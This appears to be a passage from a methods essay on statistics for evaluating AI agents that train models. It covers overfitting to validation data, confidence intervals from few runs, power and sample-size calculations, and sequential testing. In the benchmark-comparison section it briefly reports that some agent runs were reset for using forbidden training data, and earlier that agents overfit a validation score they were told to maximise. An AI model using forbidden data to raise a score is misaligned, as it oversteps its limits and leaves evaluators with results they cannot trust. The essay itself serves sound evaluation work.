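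Agents can overfit when the set-up allows it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10 percent better than the score on held-out data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for a way to predict a model's score on a 107-task benchmark from only 32 of the tasks. Over 34 versions, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

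*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* proposes a check for gains that depend on quirks of the validation data. A second agent tries to reproduce the result from the training data and a short description of the winning method, without access to the validation data or the first agent's code. Gains that depend on those quirks should disappear in the reproduction.

Some of a winning program's value may lie in the details of its code, though, so a failed reproduction doesn't prove that the original score was luck. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several programs for the same idea and compared the selected program with newly written ones on 31 classification tasks. The selected program was better by 0.38 accuracy points in one set-up and 0.45 in another. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals that begin just above zero.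 If the difference is real, keeping the winning program gives slightly higher accuracy than keeping only the idea and writing new code for it.

### How big must an improvement be?

Some automated research systems accept an improvement only if it is clearly larger than the noise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to develop spacecraft controllers. The system first trains a fixed baseline with several seeds and measures the standard deviation of the scores. After the search, it retrains the best few candidates with new seeds and accepts one only if its new average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations. It reports this new average instead of the candidate's original score from the search.

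*AutoScientists* (2026), in which several agents build on one shared best program, applies a similar margin during the search. It accepts a program immediately if the gain exceeds two standard deviations, and retrains it with a second seed if the gain is smaller. The check matters because a false improvement to the shared program would affect every agent's later comparisons.

A margin of two standard deviations does not account for the number of attempts. If the baseline is known exactly and the candidates are no better than it, the best of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the baseline and usually miss the margin, while the best of a hundred will average 2.51 and usually pass. Retraining with new seeds, as Jain and Linares do, solves this because a lucky first score does not affect the second.

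Stricter rules can also discard real improvements. Hu and Tang compared several rules with keeping whatever scored higher. One rule chose a candidate on half of the 16 validation questions and confirmed it on the other half. Its final accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be chance. With a conventional significance test, accuracy was 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on a question-classification task. Hu and Tang suggest that the simple rule did so well because it is already strict: once a lucky version has won, a challenger must beat its inflated score on the same questions. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

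Scoring the first and last versions at the end on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

### When the last model is not the best

Keeping the model with the best score is often much better than keeping the last one, even when the score is noisy. In the five-round experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model with the highest visible score was produced before the last round in seven of nine combinations of agent and base model. With Claude Opus 5, the last model was on average 1.0 points better than the base model on questions the agent had never seen, while the model with the best visible score was 2.3 points better. Luck on the visible questions cannot explain this difference, because the final test used new ones.

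Wang and colleagues also used the hidden scores to pick the best round separately for each subject. These picks scored 2.0 points higher on average than the models with the best visible scores. They attribute this gap to having to deliver one model for all five subjects, but much of it could be luck. The best of five equally good rounds scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the average for a single round, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, typical of the spreads between their seeds, would produce the whole gap.

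## How should the uncertainty of a score be reported?

An error bar on an agent's score should show how much the score might change if the agent did the whole task again. Evaluators can estimate this variation only from independent agent runs, so the sample size is the number of runs. Testing each delivered model on more questions, or retraining it many times, does not increase the sample size.

### 1,500 answers from three runs

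Suppose an agent trains a model three times, and the three models answer 22, 28 and 46 percent of 500 test questions correctly. The average is 32 percent. An evaluator who pools all 1,500 answers gets a standard error of $\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.68/1500}$, or 1.2 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval of 29.6 to 34.4 percent, which contains none of the three scores. If the evaluator instead treats each run's score as one observation, the standard deviation is 12.5 points, the standard error is 7.2, and the interval is 1 to 63 percent, about thirteen times as wide as the pooled one.

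Pooling the answers is wrong here because all 500 answers from one model depend on the data and settings the agent chose in that run, so they are not independent. Counting retrained models as extra runs causes the same error, as in the earlier example of twelve scores from three runs.

Testing one model once gives no information about variation between runs. Raoof and colleagues tested two of their three trained models only once, and they say the error bars for those two cover only the variation due to which questions were in the test.

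### An interval for 23.2 ± 1.8

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led PostTrainBench with 23.2 ± 1.8, where the ± is one standard deviation over three passes. The standard error is $1.8/\sqrt{3} = 1.04$ points. With the multiplier of 4.30 for three runs, the 95 percent interval is

$$23.2 \pm 4.30 \times 1.04 = 18.7 \text{ to } 27.7$$

The error bar in Rank and colleagues' chart runs only from 21.4 to 25.0. They label it correctly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 95 percent interval. With three runs whose scores follow a normal distribution, a bar extending one standard deviation either side of their average contains the long-run mean 77 percent of the time.

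Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 ± 1.1, which gives an interval of 18.9 to 24.3. The two intervals overlap, but that alone does not settle the comparison, because two 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the difference between the means is statistically clear. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself. Welch's method does this without assuming that both agents vary equally:

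$$d \pm t_\nu\sqrt{a_1 + a_2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{s_i^2}{n_i}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(a_1+a_2)^2}{\dfrac{a_1^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{a_2^2}{n_2-1}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two means, $s_i$ and $n_i$ are each agent's standard deviation and number of runs, and $t_\nu$ is a multiplier that shrinks as $\nu$ grows. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.22. Since $\nu$ is 3.3, the multiplier is 3.02 and the interval is −2.1 to 5.3, so Claude Opus 4.6 could be five points better or two points worse. Two equally good agents would differ by at least 1.6 points in about 27 percent of such comparisons.

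Evaluators can estimate the spread somewhat better if they assume that all ten agents with repeated passes vary equally, which the data do not contradict. The shared standard deviation of about 2.5 points then comes from 30 passes instead of three, and the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.09. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 narrows to about 20 to 26. The interval for its lead becomes 1.6 ± 4.3, slightly wider than before, because the scores of these two agents happened to vary less than average. Under either method, three runs are not enough to tell the two agents apart.

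### Intervals that leave the scale

The t interval assumes that runs scatter around their mean in a bell curve, but some agents' scores don't. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 30.8 ± 50.8 on function calling. If those figures come from three scores, the 95 percent interval is −95 to 157, although scores can only range from 0 to 100. An author checklist printed with *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) includes a warning against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. Cutting the interval off at 0 and 100 removes the impossible values, but it then covers the whole scale, because three such scores give little information about the average.

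The t interval can also be far too narrow, which is harder to notice. Suppose an agent scores 90 in a third of its runs and 1.5 in the rest, so its long-run mean is 31. In 8 of 27 sets of three runs, all three score 1.5, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1.5. In 1 of 27 sets, all three runs score 90, and the interval shrinks to 90. In the other 18 sets, the interval extends past both ends of the scale. The 95 percent interval therefore contains the long-run mean only 67 percent of the time.

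In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, one agent's three runs on a single task earned between 0 and 67.9 percent of the points, although the software started in the same state each time. On another task, a model scored 0.10 in all three runs. *SaaS-Bench* suggests that this failure is deterministic, but an agent with a one-in-three chance of doing better on each run would still score low in all three about 30 percent of the time.

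Scores averaged over many tasks are closer to a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues applied a standard test of normality to their twelve sets of ten benchmark scores, and only one set departed significantly from a bell curve. But each of those scores averages 500 tasks, and ten scores are too few to detect a moderate departure, so their result doesn't justify assuming a bell curve when an agent trains one model for one task.

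### Resampling three scores

The bootstrap is a popular way to calculate a confidence interval without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and calculates its mean score. After the evaluator has done this thousands of times, the 95 percent interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these means.

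With three runs, the percentile bootstrap can draw only 27 equally likely samples. One of them contains the lowest score three times, and another contains the highest score three times. Each has a probability of 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. For scores of 20, 25 and 30 it is 20 to 30, while the t interval is 12.6 to 37.4.

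All three runs score on the same side of the agent's median $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25$ percent of the time, and the range between them then misses the median. If the scores are symmetric, the median is also the mean, so this 95 percent interval contains the mean only 75 percent of the time. When all three runs fail, the interval has zero width, like the t interval, because resampling three identical scores produces no spread.

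The problem persists with somewhat larger samples. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tried the bootstrap on reinforcement-learning results. According to Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10 percent of the time with fewer than ten runs, instead of the intended 5 percent. Welch's method also exceeded 5 percent, but by less.

### Raw scores and thresholds

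An evaluator with three runs can print all three scores, which takes barely more space than a mean and a ±. *Automating ML for Science* lists every repeated run next to the mean and standard deviation, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka plot each run that followed the rules as a separate mark. If Rank and colleagues had printed the scores behind 30.8 ± 50.8, readers would know which scores it combines.

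A standard deviation from three runs is still useful as a description of how much those runs varied. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on optimisation problems, presents it that way and deliberately does not call it a confidence interval. But it included one of the three runs because that run resembled the result in the main table, so the true spread may be larger than the reported one.

A safety claim often depends on whether runs cross a capability threshold. If $c$ of $n$ runs cross it, the exact binomial interval gives a range for the long-run share of runs that would. Its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

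$$\sum_{i=c}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

The lower limit is the success rate at which $c$ or more successes would have a 2.5 percent probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which $c$ or fewer would. When no run succeeds, the lower limit is 0, and when every run succeeds, the upper limit is 1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the earlier PFDelta threshold of 60 percent in two of four runs, so the interval for its success rate is 7 to 93 percent.

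The exact interval never leaves the possible range, and it works for two-peaked scores because it requires only that runs be independent and have the same chance of success. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the Wilson interval, an approximation that also stays within range. In their study, 144 of 156 runs were usable, which gives a Wilson interval of 87.0 to 95.5 percent. For two successes in four runs, the Wilson interval is 15 to 85 percent, noticeably narrower than the exact interval. The exact interval is safer with few runs because it contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, while the Wilson interval can do so less often.

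Reducing scores to successes and failures discards information about how close each run came to the threshold. Evaluators also need to set the threshold before they see the scores, because otherwise they could place it just above the best run.

### Combining many tasks

A benchmark with many tasks offers more ways to use a few runs per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed two of them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* after finding that researchers often drew conclusions from too few runs.

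The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each task separately. For PostTrainBench, the evaluator would draw three runs with replacement from each of the 28 tasks, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. The totals can take a huge number of values, so the interval doesn't simply run from the lowest observed score to the highest. It is still somewhat too narrow, because resampling $n$ runs reproduces on average only $(n-1)/n$ of the variance. With three runs per task, the standard error is about 18 percent too small, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{3/2}$ corrects this. With ten runs per task, it is only 5 percent too small.

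Their other proposal is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest, so that a few extreme results don't dominate the average. The scores must first be on a common scale, because otherwise the method would mostly drop scores from the hardest and easiest benchmarks.

The interquartile mean is a bad choice for a claim of inability because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Suppose an agent scores 5 in six runs and 90 in the other two. The interquartile mean is 5, so a developer who reported only that figure would leave out the two runs that produced a highly capable model, which are the ones that matter for safety.

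Hierarchical models estimate the variation between tasks, between runs and between questions at the same time. Estimates for tasks or agents with few runs also use data from the others, much as the shared standard deviation narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. This helps only if the tasks or agents are similar. An agent whose scores vary unusually widely between runs would get an interval that is too narrow.

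### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract their scores task by task and calculate the interval from the differences. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two agents' average scores on task $i$ of $n$, the estimated variance of the mean difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{n}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of each agent's scores across tasks. A task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other too, so the covariance is positive and the interval is narrower than it would be for two unrelated sets of tasks.

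Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations on five coding tasks. With one run per task, one configuration led by 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. That advantage disappeared in three new runs per task. Jarmak averaged the three new runs on each task, which gave five differences between the configurations, with a mean of 0.0035 and a 95 percent interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. Treating all fifteen runs per configuration as independent would have been the same error as pooling the 1,500 answers.

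Pairing removes only the luck or difficulty that both agents share. On a single task, one agent's first run is unrelated to another's, so pairing them doesn't help. Scoring both agents' models on the same questions helps a little, but it doesn't remove the luck in how each agent built its model.

### These tasks or others like them?

Jarmak limits the conclusion to the five tasks tested, but an interval based on the spread between tasks is better suited to estimating how the two configurations would compare on other tasks of the same kind. For the five tasks alone, only the variation between repeated runs matters.

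*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for tests of language models. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. In results from 22 language models, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

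The same distinction matters for the PostTrainBench leaders. Subtracting Gemini 3.1 Pro's average on each benchmark from that of Claude Opus 4.6 gives:

| AIME | ArenaHard-Writing | BFCL | GPQA | GSM8K | HealthBench-Easy | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 7.0 | −4.5 | 4.3 | −15.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead on five of seven benchmarks, and its large deficit on HumanEval is partly due to the runs that Rank and colleagues reset for using forbidden data. The unweighted average difference is 0.8 points. If the seven benchmarks were a random sample of possible benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for that average would be −7.6 to 9.3, about twice as wide as the interval for the weighted lead on these tasks. The benchmarks were not a random sample, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide to other benchmarks. More passes through the same 28 tasks would narrow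 the interval for the weighted lead a lot and the wider interval much less.

NIST recommends considering hierarchical models for generalized accuracy. In its analysis, they gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions. They can also show why a score varies. For example, the language models NIST tested averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging logical arguments, but on the table problems they were more consistent when they repeated a question and varied more from one question to another. NIST's data come from models answering questions, which is easy to repeat many times. Three agent runs on each of 28 tasks leave much less data for checking a hierarchical model's assumptions.

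A developer who claims that an agent cannot train a dangerous model is usually making a claim about tasks in general, so the developer should report the wider interval or say that the evidence covers only the tasks tested.

### What a report should state

In January 2026, NIST published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers agent systems as well as language models. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) told evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, and keep full logs with the model version and settings. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, excluded tests of agents from the document's scope but noted that many of the practices apply to them. For an agent that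 trains models, another trial means a complete new agent run.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's average success rate together with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. The average and pass@k matter most for a claim that an agent can't do a task, because an attacker may need only one success. A company that wants to rely on an agent would care more about pass^k.

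The network also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers write down and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. This matters because ten agents form 45 pairs, and about two of those comparisons would appear significant at the 5 percent level even if all ten agents were equally good. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not plan every analysis in advance, but they label each result as planned, exploratory or added later, which lets readers judge it accordingly.

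A report on models trained by agents should state:

- The number of agent runs per task, retrainings per recipe and evaluations per model, as three separate figures. "Three seeds" could mean any of them.
- The score of every agent run, in a table or a plot.
- What the ± means, how the evaluators calculated it and which runs it covers. For three runs from a bell curve, a bar of one standard error contains the long-run mean only 58 percent of the time.
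- Which runs the evaluators excluded, reset or replaced, and why. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show their main results under four different exclusion rules.
- The versions of the language model, harness and scoring code, and the dates of the runs. The dates matter most when a company can change a hosted model without changing its name.
- The budget for each run, including time, hardware and any limit on experiments.
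- Whether the interval applies to the tasks tested or to similar tasks in general.
- Which comparisons, thresholds and exclusion rules the evaluators fixed before they saw any scores, and which they chose afterwards.

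## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on what evaluators want to find out. One run may be enough to show that an agent can beat a weak baseline, while ranking two similar agents can take more than a hundred runs of each. To choose a number, evaluators need to know roughly how much an agent's scores vary between runs and decide how small an error or difference matters to them.

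### Estimating an average

Suppose an evaluator wants to know an agent's long-run mean to within $h$ points, with 95 percent confidence. The margin of error is about two standard errors, or $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting this equal to $h$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* recommends choosing a sample size that gives a confidence interval of the desired width, as an alternative to the traditional method, which starts from a hypothesis test. This approach suits evaluators who want to know how good one agent is without comparing it with another.

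A single PostTrainBench run has a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the evaluator knew that figure in advance, a margin of error of 5 points would take 22 runs on the same task. Because the evaluator has to estimate it from the runs, the number is closer to 25. The benchmark's total score varies by about 2.5 points between passes. A margin of 2 points on that score takes about nine full passes, and a margin of 1 point takes about 27. When many runs are needed, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number.

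### Comparing two agents

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) urges language researchers to calculate power before they collect data. The usual target is 80 percent, which means missing one in five such differences. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the probability of declaring a difference between two agents that are equally good.

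Suppose each of two agents runs $n$ times, and their scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the agents were equally good, their averages would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5 percent of the time, so we call a gap larger than that statistically significant.

Now suppose the true gap is $d$. The observed gap follows a bell curve centred on $d$, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The observed gap will therefore pass the 1.96 line 80 percent of the time if $d$ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

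$$d = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If the agents vary by different amounts, $\sigma^2$ is the average of their two variances. For 90 percent power, 21 replaces 16.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied this formula to their flight-delay agents, and Bjarnason and colleagues applied it to the software issues in SWE-Bench-Verified. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for the two leaders of PostTrainBench in March 2026.

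| Comparison | Gap | Standard deviation | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays, larger against smaller language model | 0.0091 | 0.0104 | 21 |
| Flight delays, two harnesses on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.0104 | 39 |
| Flight delays, two harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.0104 | 113 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, 2-point gain | 2 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, 1-point gain | 1 | 1.5 | 36 |
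| PostTrainBench, first against second | 1.6 | 1.5 | 14 |

A "run" in the last three rows is a pass through a whole benchmark. Detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-Bench-Verified takes 36 passes of 500 tasks for each of two agents, or 36,000 attempts in total. The number of passes needed depends on the standard deviation, and ranges from 8 to 51 across the values that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

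The flight-delay run counts are probably too low for planning a new experiment. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka based them on the widest gap between harnesses they observed on each model, which tends to be partly luck. They advise evaluators to plan instead for the smallest difference that would change a decision. Even with 52 runs per harness, they had only about a 48 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0039.

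With very few runs, the formula is too optimistic because it treats the standard deviation as known. Bjarnason and colleagues list two runs per agent as enough to detect a 2-point gain when the standard deviation is 0.7. If the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from those four scores, the power is about 36 percent. Their table lists a single run for most 10-point gains, but one run of each agent gives no estimate of the spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* similarly reports that error bars based on the bell curve are usually much too small for tests with few questions.

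When the planned number of runs per agent is above about five, adding one run per agent is a good correction. With only three runs each, two agents must differ by about three standard deviations for the test to have 80 percent power. That difference is about 36 points on a single PostTrainBench task. In the flight-delay experiment, it is 0.032, which is more than the agents' average improvement over the starting code.

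A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equal. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which covers agents that look for security holes in computer systems, warns against concluding from such a result that they are. It recommends reporting Welch's test together with an effect size such as Cohen's $d$, the gap divided by the standard deviation. For the two PostTrainBench leaders, Cohen's $d$ is about 1.1, which is large by convention but very uncertain with three passes per agent. The interval for the gap itself, from −2.1 to 5.3 points, shows that uncertainty more clearly.

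### The price of a clear winner

To separate those two leaders, evaluators would need 14 passes of 28 tasks for each agent, or 784 agent runs in all. Processor rental costs up to $840 per pass, so all 28 passes would cost at most $23,520. Rank and colleagues put the model fees at $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $225 to $310 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They quote these fees "per run", but they must mean a full pass, because they list about $420 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose logged HumanEval run cost only $4.62. Fourteen passes for each agent would add $11,550 to $14,840 in fees, for a total of about $35,000 to $38,000.

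That estimate uses the two agents' own standard deviations, which happened to be small. With the pooled standard deviation of 2.5 points for all ten agents, the formula gives 39 passes each, at a cost of around $100,000. If the true gap is 0.8 points instead of 1.6, the number of passes quadruples. Few evaluators would pay that much to learn which of two nearly equal agents is better, and reporting a tie would be reasonable.

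### Beating a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the score of an untrained model, does not vary between agent runs. The standard error of the gap is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which halves the required number of runs:

$$n \approx \frac{8\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

In the flight-delay experiment, agents using GLM-5.3 or its smaller Flash version improved on the starting code by an average of 0.0277, which is 2.7 times the run-to-run standard deviation with the Flash version. The formula gives 1.1 runs, but it assumes that the standard deviation is known. With the correction for an unknown standard deviation, three runs would give a power of about 67 percent, and four would exceed 80 percent.

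Those counts are for showing that the agent beats the baseline on average. One run is enough to show that it *can* beat the baseline, if the margin is clearly larger than the noise from training and testing. In the flight-delay experiment, the typical gain was much larger than this noise, but the smallest gain, 0.0007, was not.

### What a pilot of three runs reveals

All these formulas require a standard deviation, and the obvious way to get one is to try the agent a few times first. For scores that follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is

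$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $s$ is the estimate from $n$ runs. The two $\chi^2$ values are the points below which a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom falls 97.5 and 2.5 percent of the time. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, which makes its range far wider.

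| Pilot runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs needed, as a multiple of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

The estimate of 14 passes for the PostTrainBench leaders is based on two sets of three scores. Together these determine a shared standard deviation only about as well as one set of five, so the required number could be anywhere from 5 to 115. Pooling all ten agents gives an estimate of 39 passes, with a range of 23 to 81, if every agent's scores vary equally from run to run.

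Scores that fall into two groups are even harder to plan for. If all three pilot runs land in the same group, the estimated standard deviation is close to zero, and the formula implies that almost no more runs are needed.

A pilot can also help evaluators divide their runs between tasks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage design that repeats every task a few times, then gives most of the remaining runs to the tasks with the most variable results. If all runs cost the same, the best split for an unweighted average is proportional to the tasks' standard deviations. For two tasks with standard deviations of 40 and 5 points, dividing 18 runs evenly gives the average a standard error of 6.7 points, while giving 16 runs to the first task and 2 to the second reduces it to 5.3.

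In practice, however, the true standard deviations are unknown. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that evaluators need a pilot, past records or some other source that they specify in advance. A tiny pilot can mislead here too. On a task where the agent succeeds one time in three, two pilot runs agree 56 percent of the time, and an evaluator who sees them agree would give the fewest extra runs to one of the most variable tasks.

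### New agent runs or more retraining?

Evaluators who want an agent's long-run mean can pay for another agent run or retrain a recipe they already have. Retraining is often much cheaper, but it reduces only part of the variance. Let $c_A$ be the cost of running the agent once and $c_T$ the cost of training and testing one model with its recipe. With $n$ agent runs and $m$ models per recipe, the total cost and the variance of the mean are

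$$C = n\,(c_A + m\,c_T), \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_A^2 + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between recipes, and $\sigma_T^2$ includes evaluation noise because each model takes the test once. Multiplying the two expressions removes $n$:

$$CV = c_A\sigma_A^2 + c_T\sigma_T^2 + m\,c_T\sigma_A^2 + \frac{c_A\sigma_T^2}{m}$$

For a given budget, the best $m$ is the one that makes this product smallest. Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

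$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_A\,\sigma_T^2}{c_T\,\sigma_A^2}}$$

Suppose an agent run costs $45, retraining costs $5, and the budget is $3,000. In the earlier invented example with twelve scores, the variance between recipes was 49, and training and evaluation noise added 7. The formula gives $m = \sqrt{(45 \times 7)/(5 \times 49)} = 1.1$, so the evaluators should train one model per recipe. They can then afford 60 agent runs, with a standard error of 0.97 points. Training six models per recipe would leave money for only 40 agent runs and raise the standard error to 1.12 points.

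The best $m$ changes if training is unstable. With a variance of 20 between recipes and 80 from training, it is 6. The 40 agent runs with six models each give a standard error of 0.91, compared with 1.29 for 60 runs with one model each.

In the flight-delay experiment, the standard deviation between agent runs was about fifty times the effect of retraining. A second training run per recipe would be worthwhile there only if an agent run cost more than about 5,700 times as much as retraining.

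### Stopping when the result looks good

Adding runs until the difference between two agents becomes significant makes false positives much more common. An evaluator might do this because runs are expensive, starting with three and checking the result before adding more. But even when the agents are equally good, the gap between their average scores fluctuates as scores come in. Each check is another chance for the gap to appear significant by luck, and the evaluator stops as soon as it does.

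If the evaluator tests at the 5 percent level after each of several equal batches of runs, the chance of falsely declaring a difference is about 8 percent with two batches, 14 percent with five and 19 percent with ten. With unlimited runs, the evaluator would eventually find a "significant" difference between any two equal agents. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks control programs for robots, describes this repeated testing as the mechanism behind many common forms of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. A developer who keeps adding runs until an agent's average drops below a threshold introduces the same kind of bias.

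The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Evaluators who want the option of stopping early can plan five checks of the results and use a 1 percent significance level at each, which keeps the overall probability of a false positive at or below 5 percent. The stricter level raises the maximum number of runs by about half. In Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations, detecting a 1-point gain takes up to 53 runs per agent instead of 36, but a much larger gain would show up at an early check.

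A confidence sequence allows a look after every run. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which uses this method to evaluate game-playing agents, defines it as a series of intervals that *all* contain the true mean with a probability of at least 95 percent:

$$P(\text{for every } t \ge 1:\ \mu \in \mathrm{CI}_t) \ge 0.95$$

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. The intervals in a confidence sequence remain valid whenever the experimenter stops, so they have to be wider. Reaching the same precision therefore takes more observations, which is practical when an agent can play thousands of hands of a card game but difficult when each observation takes ten hours.

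Sequential methods save the most testing when the difference between models is large. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model tests, telling two close models apart may still take almost the whole benchmark. The survey also covers methods that drop weak candidates early and use the remaining budget on likely winners, which suits an evaluator who only wants to find the best of many agents.

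Choosing the number of runs from a pilot does much less harm than stopping once the result looks good, as long as the choice depends only on the spread of the pilot scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread within each agent's runs doesn't indicate which agent is ahead.

### Can many tasks replace many runs?

Few benchmarks come close to these run counts. The online guide to *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) recommends running the agent at least three times per competition and reporting the mean with one standard error. At the standard limit of 24 hours for each of 75 competitions, that takes up to 5,400 hours of machine time. The guide suggests a set of 22 easier competitions for those who cannot run all 75. On that set, the leaderboard gives one system a score of 90.91 ± 0.00 because it won 20 medals in every run, although its long-run average is not known that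 exactly.

Three runs can be enough to detect a large difference. *ScienceFlow* won 54, 53 and 51 medals in its three runs, an average of 70.2 percent with a standard error of 1.2. The best earlier result it cites is 65.3 percent with a standard error of 0.8. Welch's method puts the lead between 0.7 and 9.1 points, a wide interval but entirely above zero.

Many other results come from single runs, including those of most of the less prominent agents in PostTrainBench. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 16 agents speed up 32 scientific programs and gave 14 of the agents one eight-hour run per task.

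The best defence of this practice is that averaging over tasks also averages out luck. Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks $K$ times each. Let $V_{\text{task}}$ be the variance of its long-run mean between tasks and $V_{\text{run}}$ the variance between its runs on the same task. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task the evaluator cares about, the average score has the variance

$$\frac{V_{\text{task}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{nK} = \frac{K\,V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}}{N}$$

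where $N = nK$ is the total number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same decomposition for questions and repeated answers, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. For a fixed $N$, the variance is smallest when $K = 1$. With standard deviations of 30 points between tasks and 12 between runs, 84 runs on 84 different tasks give a standard error of 3.5 points. Three runs on each of 28 tasks give 5.8.

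Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation between runs. In an earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, on which eight agents ran three times, one agent's score on one task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, while its average over 32 tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. Liu and colleagues caution that their intervals for single-run results, which come from resampling the tasks, leave out variation between runs. That is probably too pessimistic, because luck that is independent from task to task makes the single-run scores more spread out, and the intervals already reflect that spread.

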